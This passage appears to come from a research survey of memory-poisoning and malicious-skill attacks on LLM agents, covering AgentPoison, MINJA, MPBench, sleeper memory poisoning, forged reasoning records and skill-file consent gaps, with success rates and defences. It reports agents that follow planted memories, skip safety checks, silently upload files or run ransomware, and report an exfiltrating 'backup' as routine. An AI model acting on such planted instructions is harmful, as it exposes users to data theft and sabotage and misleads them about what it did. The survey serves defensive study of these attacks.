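In the code-review experiment, Shahriar and colleagues found that models often changed a verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw. The context had changed the verdict, and the model then gave a technical reason that did not support it. The researchers' ten-word limit on explanations left little room for a full account, but *Trusting the Tool* cites other work in which even correct verdicts often came with fabricated or unverifiable reasoning.

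Extended reasoning does not reliably prevent sycophancy either. Pulipaka and colleagues compared versions of two models with and without it and found almost no difference in sycophancy, which was close to 100 per cent in both.

The replay test can measure hidden influence. A tester takes the cases where adding the memory changed the label and counts how many explanations mention the memory. If 30 of 50 do, the other 20 left out something that changed the answer. A mention alone is weak evidence of influence, since a model can cite a note and still give the label it would have given without it. The count is also less reliable when the memory entry is itself past reasoning, genuine or forged, because the model can repeat it as if it had just worked it out from the evidence. Published counts like this seem to be lacking for triage, phishing and medical agents.

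## How untrusted content gets written into memory

In the experiments so far, researchers put the misleading memories in place themselves. A real attacker first has to get an entry into the store. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) groups attacks partly by the access the attacker needs: writing records directly, sending the agent queries or files, or leaving content where the agent will come across it. Early studies assumed more access than most outsiders have.

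### Attackers with access to the store or the chat

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can add records directly to an agent's memory and knows which embedding model searches it. The attack works only when the user's request contains a trigger, which is a short phrase. An algorithm chooses the phrase so that requests containing it have embeddings close to one another and far from those of ordinary requests. The planted records contain the same phrase, so the agent retrieves them when a request includes it, while other requests work as usual.

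The tests covered a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a medical-records agent, running GPT-3.5 or Llama 3. Their stores held between about 700 and 23,000 entries, and the attacker added 2 to 20. When a request contained the trigger, the search returned only planted records 81.2 per cent of the time, and the agent chose the attacker's action in 59.4 per cent of those cases. The final harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6 per cent of all triggered requests.

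The last figure is higher than expected from the other two, since 81.2 per cent of 59.4 per cent is only 48 per cent. Searches that returned both planted and genuine records may explain some of the difference, and the agents' own errors probably explain more. With Llama 3, the medical agent was right only 33 to 38 per cent of the time even without an attack. Under attack, it chose the attacker's action in at most 21.5 per cent of cases after retrieval, but the study counted harm in 66 to 69 per cent.

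*MEMSAD* (2026) repeated the attack on a store of 1,000 entries with GPT-4o-mini. The trigger still retrieved the planted records every time. The agent acted on them in 20 per cent of cases when it could only reply in text and in 48 per cent when it could call tools.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary chat messages and needs no direct access to the memory store. It works on agents that save past exchanges as examples and share one store among all users. In the medical version, the attacker asks a routine question about one patient and adds a false reason to consult another patient's record. The agent reasons accordingly, and the software saves the question with the reasoning. The attacker repeats this, shortening the false reason each time, until the store holds ordinary-looking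 questions followed by the wrong reasoning. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these examples and copies their reasoning.

Across three agents running GPT-4 or GPT-4o, 98.2 per cent of the attack queries produced the intended false reasoning, as did 76.8 per cent of later queries about the victim. The researchers mixed in harmless queries from other users, but none concerned the victim.

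Genuine memories already in the store seem to make these attacks much less successful. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, gave a medical agent six genuine memories before the attack, two of them about the targeted patient. With GPT-4o-mini, the injection rate fell from 100 to 27 per cent and the attack's success rate from 62 to 7 per cent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the injection rate stayed near 100 per cent, but the success rate fell from 53 per cent to zero. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test used only one pair of patients and the agent ranked memories by matching characters instead of meaning. A reduction is plausible because genuine records about a patient compete with false ones for the few places in the context.

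MINJA also depends on the shared store. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker has to take over the victim's account first.

### An attacker who only supplies something to read

Dash and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who writes a web page, document, email or other data that the agent will read during a normal task. Anyone who can email an assistant's user can do this. The attacker cannot see or edit the memory, change the system prompt, or send messages as the user, and does not know which model the agent runs or what its memory already holds.

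The attacker has to make the agent save something, control what it saves, and have the entry come back in a later session and affect the agent's behaviour. Dash and colleagues describe four channels through which content can be written to memory.

| Write channel | What triggers the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to remember something | The instruction itself |
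| Standing save policy | Any incoming content that seems to meet the policy in the system prompt | The model's judgement of what meets the policy |
| Compaction | A length limit or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model's summary |
| Experience turned into a procedure | The course of a task, such as a new workflow, a recovered error or a correction from the user | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable |

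They also identify nine weaknesses that open these channels to attackers. Two of them affect explicit commands, save policies and compaction. First, the context mixes text from every source, so a stranger's web page can influence a decision about what to save. Second, once the model decides to save something, the software usually stores it without checking it.

The simplest way to get untrusted content into memory is an explicit command. When a user asks an agent to remember a preference, the agent stores what the user said. Because models separate instructions from data poorly, a save command inside a document can work as if the user had typed it.

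If an agent has a standing policy to save certain information, an attacker can get a false statement into memory without including a command to save it. System prompts often tell the agent to keep information that is relevant or important, as OpenClaw's did in the version that Dash and colleagues examined. This wording sets no firm boundary, so a false statement that looks useful will satisfy it. Models are also bad at tracking which source a statement came from when the context contains several. The security agent from the earlier example might read an email saying that host X undergoes maintenance every night, which looks like the kind of operational detail its policy tells it to keep.

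Compaction has the same problem with sources, plus two more weaknesses. Summarization prompts rarely tell the model to separate trusted from untrusted text. An attacker can also influence when compaction happens by using a long document to fill the context window while the attacker's claim is still in it.

Some of the confusion over sources arises in the software before any model reads the text. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested the compaction prompts and formatting code of nine open-source coding agents. Five turn the conversation into a single string before summarising it, with plain-text labels for each speaker, while the other four keep each message's role in a separate field. With the single-string agents, the summary presented untrusted text posing as the user's as the user's own words in 87 to 100 per cent of attempts, which never happened with the other four.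 These summaries carry a long session forward and need not enter long-term memory, but an agent that saves its summaries would save the error too.

Keeping roles separate does not show whether a statement in a document is true. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that when leading models write summaries, they usually flag injected instructions but seldom flag injected data that looks like an ordinary record.

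The last channel is skill creation, in which Hermes can turn a completed task into a reusable procedure without being asked. Dash and colleagues count skills that a user requests as explicit commands instead. If an attacker gets a harmful step into the task, Hermes may copy it into the skill, because nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it. Hermes also revises its skills after using them. It treats every step that ran without an error as confirmed, including the harmful one, and later steps may come to depend on that step. Dash and colleagues describe this reinforcement as a consequence of the design, but their benchmark does not measure it over repeated revisions.

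An agent can also form a bad memory from events that are all genuine. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared memories that six models built from clean and manipulated histories. Some of the manipulations left each experience true and successful, and changed only which experiences the agent kept, the circumstances they came from, or the order in which it processed them. Each of these changes could lead to undesirable behaviour later. With some methods of updating memory, reordering identical experiences was enough to cause it. The researchers set the selection and order directly, so the results show that memory formation is fragile but not that an outsider could control it.

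### Six classes of attack

Dash and colleagues sort attacks into six classes according to the weakness they exploit. The names in the table are simplified.

| Class | What the attacker supplies | Write channel | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to save something | Explicit command | Strong |
| Conditional command | An instruction to save something once the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing to a question | Explicit command | Strong |
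| Repeated claim | One claim made several times, in the same or different words | Compaction | Strong |
| Plausible fact | A false statement about the user or the world, with no instruction | Save policy | Weak |
| False precedent | An invented record of a successful task that includes a harmful step | Save policy | Weak |
| Harmful skill step | A task with a harmful step that the agent turns into a skill | Experience turned into a procedure | Weak |

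A conditional command instructs the model to write to memory when the user says something they are likely to say anyway. The model then writes to memory after a genuine user message, even though the user agreed to something else. Repeating a claim works because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance when choosing what to include in a summary.

The signal is strong if the raw text contains a pattern that a classifier could find, such as a command to save. A plausible fact or a false precedent contains no such pattern, and the detectors that Dash and colleagues tried mostly missed these attacks. The label "strong" fits repeated claims less well than commands, because only some of the benchmark's repeated claims are phrased as orders, and its templates also allow versions that blend into a document's normal prose.

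### Write success on two agents

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, to measure the attacks. Each attack class has 600 cases, except harmful skill steps, which has 240. A model generated the cases from templates, covering seven areas of work such as email, calendars, web browsing and running scripts.

Each case has two sessions. In the first, the agent reads material containing the attacker's text while doing a task for the user. An LLM judge then checks the memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it, which gives the write success rate. In the second session, the user asks a new question on a related subject, and the judge checks whether the response reflects the planted entry. Dash and colleagues call this second measure the retrieval success rate ("later influence" in the table), but it counts changes in behaviour, so an entry that the agent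 retrieves and ignores scores as a failure.

Both agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, ran the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. Later influence is measured as a share of successful writes, so multiplying it by the write success rate gives the share of all attempts that both enter memory and later influence the agent.

| Class | OpenClaw: written | Later influence | Start to finish | Hermes: written | Later influence | Start to finish |
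|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Plausible fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Harmful skill step | – | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
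| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

OpenClaw has no figures for skill steps because it does not write skills from its own experience.

OpenClaw and Hermes save conditional commands to memory almost equally often, so nearly all of the difference in how many commands influence the second session arises after they are saved. Out of 100 conditional commands, OpenClaw saves about 68, and 13.8 per cent of those, or about 9, influence the second session. Hermes saves 76, and 92.8 per cent of those, or about 70, do so.

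Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two agents load memory. Hermes starts every session with its memory already in the context, whereas OpenClaw has to search for an entry.

Hermes and OpenClaw also differ at the first stage, where Hermes saved 64.5 per cent of plausible facts and OpenClaw saved 8.3 per cent. According to Dash and colleagues, Hermes has a much more permissive save policy, and its small memory reaches its compaction limit more easily. A permissive policy helps attackers most when the injected text contains no command, because the model then has to decide for itself that the text is worth keeping.

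Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not isolate either, because the agents differ in many ways and nobody ran Hermes with OpenClaw's save policy or with automatic loading turned off. The Hermes results also show that loading an entry does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Planted commands influenced 86 to 93 per cent of later sessions, but false precedents only 35 per cent.

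On both agents, false precedents got into memory more often than explicit commands did, so a strong signal did not reliably help an attacker. The model may have learned in training to resist obvious orders in outside text, though the study did not test this.

The rates could be quite different in real use. Other models may be more or less careful than GPT-OSS-120B, which is well behind the best models now available. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark placed the attacker's text beside the user's request, labelled it as outside data, and told the agent not to trust it. A deployed agent would fetch the text with a tool and might get no such warning. On the other hand, the question in the second session always concerned the subject of the planted entry. For many real entries, a relevant request would come much later, and for some it would never come.

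### Poisoning by email and calendar invitation

Some memory systems save everything, so an attacker doesn't need to influence what they save. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studies office assistants of this kind. The assistant monitors an inbox and calendar and saves each new message to memory as a summary, a set of facts or the full text. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email or invitation containing false information or a false work procedure. When the user later makes a routine request, such as sending a message to a client, the assistant retrieves the saved entry.

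The researchers wrote 16 scenarios with four kinds of goal: causing wrong outputs, revealing private information, secretly sending information to an outsider, and making the agent exceed its authority. They tested five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) with four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran each test five times, starting with a memory of a simulated five-day working week.

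On average, about 98 per cent of the attacks reached the memory. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the assistants later retrieved about 94 per cent of the planted entries. The activation rate, measured after retrieval, averaged about 60 per cent across all models.

The high write rate mostly reflects the design of the memory systems. Only Mem0 and ExpeL fell below 100 per cent, and both rewrite what they read before saving it, which sometimes removes the attacker's content. ExpeL, which stores past runs as examples instead of facts, also had the lowest activation rates, from 28 to 63 per cent depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think the model treats an example as less authoritative than a fact. But ExpeL was by far the most vulnerable to a standard prompt injection, which succeeded 92 per cent of the time in the session where it arrived.

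The assistants saved those standard injections to memory about as often as the purpose-written attacks, but the standard injections influenced later sessions in at most 16.7 per cent of cases. The assistants seldom retrieved them because the wording did not resemble the user's later requests. The researchers had worded each purpose-written attack to resemble the kind of request it targeted.

The wording of a planted entry also affected what it could achieve. Torres and colleagues wrote each attack once as firm instructions and once as polite description. The descriptions were much less effective at making an agent exceed its authority, because the agent tended to treat them as optional, but they were more effective at getting it to reveal private information.

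Torres and colleagues built these assistants instead of using existing products. They added email and calendar tools to research memory systems and changed how MemoryOS saves its entries. Their write rate therefore applies to assistants that store every message. A product that saves selectively could do much better, as OpenClaw did on MPBench.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, shows the same pattern with a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Luna. It adds the attacker's text to a single tool output and then lets the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Four memory systems stored at least part of the text in 98 to 99 per cent of runs, and Mem0 did so in 61 per cent. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in only 8 to 21 per cent of later tasks, depending on the memory system.

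Mem0 probably did better because it uses a model to extract facts from each session and discards the rest. But when Yang and colleagues had another model revise the attacker's text to suit each memory system, Mem0 stored it in 77 per cent of runs.

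## How a planted memory acts in later sessions

In *Hidden in Memory*, published in May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues measured the three stages of an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning: writing, retrieval and use. A document causes an assistant to save a false memory about its user, and the memory stays dormant until a later conversation makes it relevant. The attacker controls only the document.

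The researchers built 700 test cases, each pairing a document, such as a news article, court case or email, with a false memory. Of these, 500 had behaviour goals, in which the memory was a claim about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. The other 200 had agent-action goals, in which the memory was meant to change what an agent does with its tools, such as where it sends exported files. The researchers used the same template for every memory, so the attacker did not have to tailor the attack to each document.

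Either the assistant saved memories itself with a tool, or a separate model, called an external memory manager, decided what to keep. An LLM judge counted a write as successful only if the saved entry kept the attacker's meaning.

| Write success rate | Behaviour, own tool | Behaviour, external manager | Agent action, own tool | Agent action, external manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
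| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The external manager received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the false claim had to appear in the reply before the manager could save it. When Pulipaka and colleagues replayed the same conversations through five manager models, the average write rate ranged from 24.3 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model used in the main tests.

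The rates also depend on the attack. With an older, simpler method, the two GPT models used their own tools to save under 5 per cent of the behaviour goals and Claude saved none, while Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek still saved 62 to 79 per cent. Claude's lower figures in the table may therefore reflect the attack template used there as well as the model's caution.

### Related and unrelated requests

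For the later stages, the researchers took 400 of the false memories, 200 of each kind, and started new sessions without the original document. They tested behaviour goals in a short conversation and agent-action goals with a task in a simulated OpenClaw environment. Half of the requests concerned the same subject as the memory. A separate model read each request and selected memories to add to the context. To measure use of the memories, the researchers assumed that retrieval had succeeded.

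| Range across six models | Related requests | Unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: retrieval rate | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Behaviour: use rate | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Agent action: retrieval rate | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Agent action: use rate | 60–89% | 6–17% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5 per cent of the planted memories with its own tool, but when they were already in its context, it used them for 60 per cent of related agent-action requests. This was still the lowest use rate among the models for such requests.

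Retrieval by embedding similarity was much less selective. In stores of 40 to 60 memories, a search for the five closest entries returned the planted agent-action memory for 98 to 99 per cent of unrelated requests. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to how closely operational requests resemble one another. The harmless memories may also have contributed, since they came from earlier work on chat assistants and perhaps few were about operational tasks. Unrelated requests retrieved 3 to 6 per cent of the memories planted for behaviour goals when the search returned five entries, and 34 to 44 per cent when it returned fifteen.

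### Multiplying the stages

For GPT-5.5 with an external manager, the rates for related agent-action requests give

0.465 × 0.96 × 0.79 = 0.35

About 35 per cent of attempts would then end with the agent doing what the attacker wanted. This calculation assumes that the memories the manager saves are as likely as the others to return and influence the agent, which may be false. GPT-5.5's manager saved memories aimed at data theft far less often than those aimed at sabotage, yet every model acted on data-theft memories more often than on any other kind. If agents most readily follow the memories that are hardest to save, the 35 per cent estimate is too high.

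Pulipaka and colleagues also ran a coupled analysis, following the same cases through all three stages. For GPT-5.5 on related agent-action requests, the overall rate was 65 per cent, the product of a write rate of 79.0 per cent, a retrieval rate of 98.7 per cent and a use rate of 83.3 per cent.

Most of the gap between 35 and 65 per cent comes from the write rate. The external manager in the coupled analysis seems to have handled only retrieval, because the write rate there, 79.0 per cent, is much closer to GPT-5.5's rate with its own tool than to 46.5 per cent. Replacing 46.5 with 79.0 per cent in the first calculation raises the product to 60 per cent. The remaining five points are within the margin of error for 100 cases, so independence is a reasonable approximation here.

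In the same coupled analysis, no model followed the planted memory in more than 5 per cent of attempts when the request was unrelated to it. On related agent-action requests, Claude followed it in 3 per cent of attempts, saving three memories out of 100 and acting on all three.

### Entries that resemble useful context

Pulipaka and colleagues call the main cause contextual assimilation. A planted memory works best when it looks like a preference, a constraint or a step in the user's workflow, because the model can then follow it and still complete the request. For example, a false medical condition in memory can change a meal plan that otherwise answers the user's question well. The false detail doesn't obviously conflict with the request, and the model is meant to use such details from memory.

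How well the memory fits the task also seems to explain some of the variation between kinds of work. Across all six models and both kinds of request, agents acted on the planted memory in 90 per cent of server-administration sessions, 40 per cent of security-incident response sessions, and 9 per cent of social-media sessions. Each kind of work had its own set of false memories, so the differences may partly reflect the memories themselves.

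The studies measured different outcomes, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Dabas and colleagues, who found that notes about a user's private life often changed tool settings in unrelated professional tasks. A general preference for speed can push almost any setting towards "quick", but a false memory about exported files can do little until the agent exports a file.

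When models did not act on a memory, they usually ignored it without comment. GPT-5.5 explicitly refused in 12 of the 108 agent-action sessions where it did not follow the memory, and Claude in 49 of 134. A user who gets no warning has no reason to delete the entry, so it can influence a later request that is more closely related to it.

### The effect of the surrounding software

A model's write rate depends heavily on the product around it. Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed the setups of three assistants, including the system prompt, the memory tool, where memories are placed and how uploaded documents are formatted. They then ran each model on 100 test cases in all three setups, using the model's own memory tool.

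| Write success rate | GPT-style setup | Claude-style setup | Gemini-style setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 saved almost every planted memory in one setup and almost none in another. The GPT-style setup presents an uploaded document as plain text, while the other two mark where the document begins and ends. This could explain much of the difference, but the researchers did not test the parts of each setup separately. The model also matters, since in the GPT-style setup Claude saved 56 per cent of agent-action memories, against 94 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 100 per cent for Gemini.

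The reconstructions relied partly on leaked prompts, so the researchers also tried 25 attacks on each company's live website. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. The results therefore transfer to real products, but the counts don't measure how often a new attack would succeed, because all of these attacks had already worked in the laboratory.

Memory software can also make a planted instruction more dangerous by dropping part of it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's PDF with payment details that are valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the details without the date, and in July it pays an invoice to an obsolete account.

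Their benchmark has 310 cases, and an attack counts as complete only if the harmful result appears in the records of the simulated services. They ran every case in 24 configurations, each combining OpenClaw or Hermes with one of four memory systems and one of three models, including GPT-5.5. The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2 per cent of cases, and 50.3 per cent ended in the harmful result. Replacing an agent's native memory with another system changed the attack completion rate by up to 16.1 percentage points.

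Chen and colleagues also asked the agents to clean up their poisoned memories. The agents removed or neutralised the malicious content and kept all the legitimate entries that the test required in only 56.1 per cent of cases. The choice of memory system mattered more here, changing the result by up to 41.3 points.

### How poison spreads through memory

Newer models have replaced most of those in the May study. MemoryDojo, a November 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tests GPT-5.6-Luna over many more sessions, with 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack.

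One planted entry can produce others. After each task, the software saves a record of the agent's actions and results. If the agent retrieved the planted entry and followed its instruction, that record can contain the instruction too. Yang and colleagues excluded retrieved memories from each new record, so the copies came from the agent's behaviour and the memory system's processing.

The table covers sequences that stay within one area of work. The first figure in each cell is for standard attack text, and the second is for attack text that another model had revised to suit the memory system. A copy is any poisoned entry other than those from the session where the attack arrived.

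| Memory system | Later tasks where poison was in context | Share of those with a copy | Later tasks where the agent obeyed | Sequences with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% → 93% | 40% → 63% | 21% → 44% | 46% → 71% |
| Graphiti | 33% → 31% | 18% → 37% | 8% → 9% | 25% → 30% |
| Letta | 65% → 72% | 23% → 54% | 15% → 46% | 17% → 51% |
| Mem0 | 57% → 72% | 22% → 46% | 8% → 21% | 15% → 40% |
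| Memora | 86% → 93% | 38% → 52% | 20% → 30% | 39% → 67% |

Graphiti keeps each session in full, but its search returns only short facts about how people and things are related, and these often omit the attacker's instruction. With Letta, the share of affected tasks is close to the share of affected sequences, which suggests that once the poison affected a sequence, it influenced most of the remaining tasks. Letta always keeps a block of core memory in the context, so poison that enters this block is present in later sessions without a search.

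Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies make an instruction look like an established requirement. The table is consistent with this, since the revised text produced more copies and more obedience. But an agent that obeys more often also creates more copies, so the experiment does not show which caused the other.

Resisting the planted text when it first arrived did not reliably protect an agent later. GPT-5.4-mini followed the revised text immediately in 48 to 72 per cent of sequences, depending on the memory system, while GPT-5.6-Luna did so in only 4 to 26 per cent. On later tasks, however, GPT-5.6-Luna followed it more often than GPT-5.4-mini with four of the five memory systems. This may be partly because the researchers tuned the text against GPT-5.6-Luna.

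In sequences that mixed all four areas of work, the planted memory's effect weakened over time with every memory system except Letta, where the agent kept obeying it in about 15 per cent of tasks. Yang and colleagues also tested filling the memory with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation before the attack. The agent then obeyed in at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and never with Letta, but 45 per cent of the sequences with Memora still had at least one affected task.

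### Harm split across entries or delayed

The attacks so far mostly put the whole harmful message in one entry. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in July, compares this design with two others. A compositional attack spreads the message over several entries that each look reasonable. For instance, one entry records that a company has two deployment environments, another that the newer one is faster, and a third that the newer one is at an address that belongs to the attacker. A dormant attack uses an entry that matters only in a particular situation, such as an instruction to copy the monthly financial report to an outside address.

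The benchmark has 1,227 hand-checked cases. The researchers ran them on ten models and three kinds of memory store, with five repeats. The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's intended response, with no defence and with one that checks each entry for consistency before saving it.

| Attack | No defence | Check before saving |
|---|---|---|
| Single entry | 45.4% | 4.8% |
| Compositional | 51.7% | 22.5% |
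| Dormant | 76.7% | 27.8% |

GPT-5 was the most vulnerable of the ten models overall, at 66.9 per cent, and GPT-4o the least, at 54.7 per cent, so newer models were not always less vulnerable.

The check works best on attacks contained in a single entry, because that entry holds all the evidence of harm. In a compositional attack, the harm appears only when the agent reads several entries together. This also makes the attack less reliable, since one missing entry can make it fail. With defences active at the write stage, 38.6 per cent of compositional attacks got into memory but failed because the later search did not return every part. When the search returned every part, 83.6 per cent of the attacks worked.

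For dormant attacks, the benchmark always supplies the situation that activates the entry, so 76.7 per cent is the success rate once that situation arises. In real use, it might never arise. Some of these entries, including the one about the financial report, also look suspicious, and a stricter check could reject them before they do anything.

To test whether the planted entries caused the wrong responses, Gao and colleagues removed them from the retrieved memories and ran the same request again. Between 89 and 96 per cent of the poisoned responses became clean, depending on the type of attack. They also measured whether the parts of a compositional attack depend on each other:

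Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

Here Δᵢ is the change in the response after removing entry *i*, Δⱼ is the same for entry *j*, and Δᵢⱼ is the change after removing both. If the two entries act separately, their effects add up and Ω is zero. If the attack needs both entries, removing either one might change the response by 0.5, and removing both would also change it by 0.5, so Ω would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The average Ω for compositional attacks was 0.18, which indicates some dependence between the entries.

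In a similar test, the dormant entries still had some effect in ordinary situations, where they were supposed to do nothing. Removing one changed the response score by about 0.17 on average in those situations, compared with 0.41 in the activating situation.

### Forged records of the agent's own reasoning

Some agents store their past reasoning as well as facts to avoid repeating work. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) shows that an attacker can forge these records. The paper's attack, FARMA, plants entries stating that the agent has already completed a safety check. In the alert example, such an entry might record that an earlier session searched the logs for host X and found only approved logins. The agent then skips the search because its memory records it as done.

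FARMA starts with three forged records and adds ten more that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The repetition makes the records more likely to appear in search results and makes the false practice seem to have a history. It also gets past defences that look for entries unlike the rest of the memory, because the forged records become the majority.

The researchers tested three agents, with 50 trials for each combination of agent, model and defence. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely with an empty memory and unsafely after the attack. An agent that imports medical records skipped its validation in every trial with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 52 per cent of the time on a question-answering agent and 48 per cent on a shopping agent. Those two agents could check the forged records against search passages or product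 listings, while the medical agent had only its memory to rely on.

FARMA assumes far more access than attacks that use a document or email. The attacker can write directly to the memory store and label the entries as the agent's own verified reasoning, which would require something like a compromised plugin or an insider. Because the comparison was with an empty memory, the results also don't show how well the attack would work against a large store of genuine records. All three models tested are well behind current ones.

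The same paper proposes a defence called SENTINEL, which screens entries before the agent saves them. Four simple filters check for suspicious words and untrusted sources. A fifth component, the Reasoning Guard, scores each apparent reasoning record on five signs of forgery:

*F* = 0.2 (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅)

Each *s* ranges from 0 to 1. The signs are a source that doesn't match the content, a claim of more past runs than the store contains, a high density of stock phrases, an implausibly perfect record, and a standard opening. The guard rejects an entry when *F* exceeds 0.5, which requires at least three signs.

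SENTINEL reduced FARMA's success rate to zero on the medical and shopping agents and to 6 per cent on the question-answering agent. In the medical test, removing SENTINEL's Reasoning Guard layer restored the attack's success rate to 100 per cent, while removing any other layer made no difference. SENTINEL also accepted all 326 genuine records in a separate test, which suggests its true rate of false alarms is below about 1 per cent for records of that kind.

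These results are weak evidence of how the guard would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. The researchers took its list of stock phrases from FARMA's templates, so they tested it on text it was designed to recognise. When Karamchandani and colleagues tried a reworded version of the attack in a preliminary test, the guard gave no significant protection. None of the five signs it checks for establishes whether the safety check described in the record took place.

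## How skill files carry malicious instructions

A command to upload a file looks normal in a skill, because a skill consists of commands, but it is out of place in an email, which is supposed to give an agent information. Schmotz and colleagues made this argument in October 2025. A filter that searches data for instructions will find them throughout a harmless skill, so finding one does not show that the skill is malicious.

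*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to other defences. Some developers train models to ignore any instruction in a tool's output, but a skill is useful only if the agent follows its instructions. Stricter designs fix the agent's plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. But an agent often opens a skill because the request leaves out the steps, so part of the plan has to come from the skill. A defence therefore has to judge whether the user would accept each instruction, which is much harder than detecting an instruction.

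### Points of entry

The description has the widest reach, since the software loads it for every installed skill at the start of a session. Li and colleagues note that text placed there can affect the agent even if it never opens the skill, and that a reviewer who skims the description to focus on the body may miss it. An honest description can also mislead an agent that hasn't opened the skill. In Tank and Nama's test, this led Claude Code to give a wrong answer about customs duties.

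The body of a skill file loads when the agent opens the skill. A harmful step there can be a few lines in a very long file. The PowerPoint skill in the Skill-Inject tests, for example, has about 253,000 characters.

In Claude Code, the body can also contain a shell command that the software runs while loading the skill. Anthropic documents this as a way to insert current information, such as a list of recent code changes. The software replaces the command with its output before passing the text to the model, so the model cannot refuse the command.

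Normally only a bundled script's output enters the model's context, so the script can take actions that don't appear there. The script may also depend on outside packages without specifying their versions. If an attacker later publishes a harmful version of one of these packages, the script can install it on the next run, even though the skill has not changed since the user reviewed it.

Finally, a skill can fetch content while it runs. A malicious author can serve harmless content during a review and replace it afterwards. An honest author's skill can also fetch a page that someone else controls, which exposes the agent to ordinary indirect prompt injection. A survey cited by Li and colleagues found references to untrusted outside instructions in about one in eight published skills.

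A malicious skill can use any of these routes to add instructions to the agent's memory. For example, a skill that can write files can add a line to CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads in every session. The line stays after the user removes the skill.

### How one approval covers later actions

In their October 2025 test, Schmotz and colleagues added a step to Anthropic's PowerPoint skill so that the agent would run a backup script after each edit. The script sent the presentation to an outside server. They then asked Claude Code to change a slide:

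1. Claude Code asked for permission to use the skill, and the user agreed.
2. It asked for permission to run the Python commands that edit the slide. The user agreed and chose the option not to be asked again.
3. The backup script was also a Python command, so the earlier approval usually covered it and the upload went ahead without another question.
4. The agent reported that it had edited the slide and made a backup.

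The user had approved editing, but the software recorded an approval for a type of command.

Cherny (2025), in *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare*, calls this kind of mismatch a consent gap. Cherny, who works for the network security vendor Cato Networks, added a helper function to Anthropic's skill for making animated GIFs. In a closed test environment, the function downloaded and ran real ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The user had approved the skill once and saw no further prompts. Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025) reported that Claude reviewed the visible code but had no access to the code that the function downloaded later.

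Li and colleagues define the gap more formally. Let *A* be all the actions the agent can take on the user's computer, and *D* the actions the skill declares in its description and settings. The user approves the skill based on *D*, but the skill can direct the agent to do anything in *A*. The gap is *A* \ *D*, the actions that are possible but undeclared. For the GIF skill, *D* is roughly "make an animation from these images", while *A* includes downloading and running other programs.

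The approval carries over to later sessions. It also remains in effect when the skill's text changes, because it applies to the skill's identity and not to a particular version. An author, or someone who takes over the author's account, can therefore edit the instructions after users have approved the skill.

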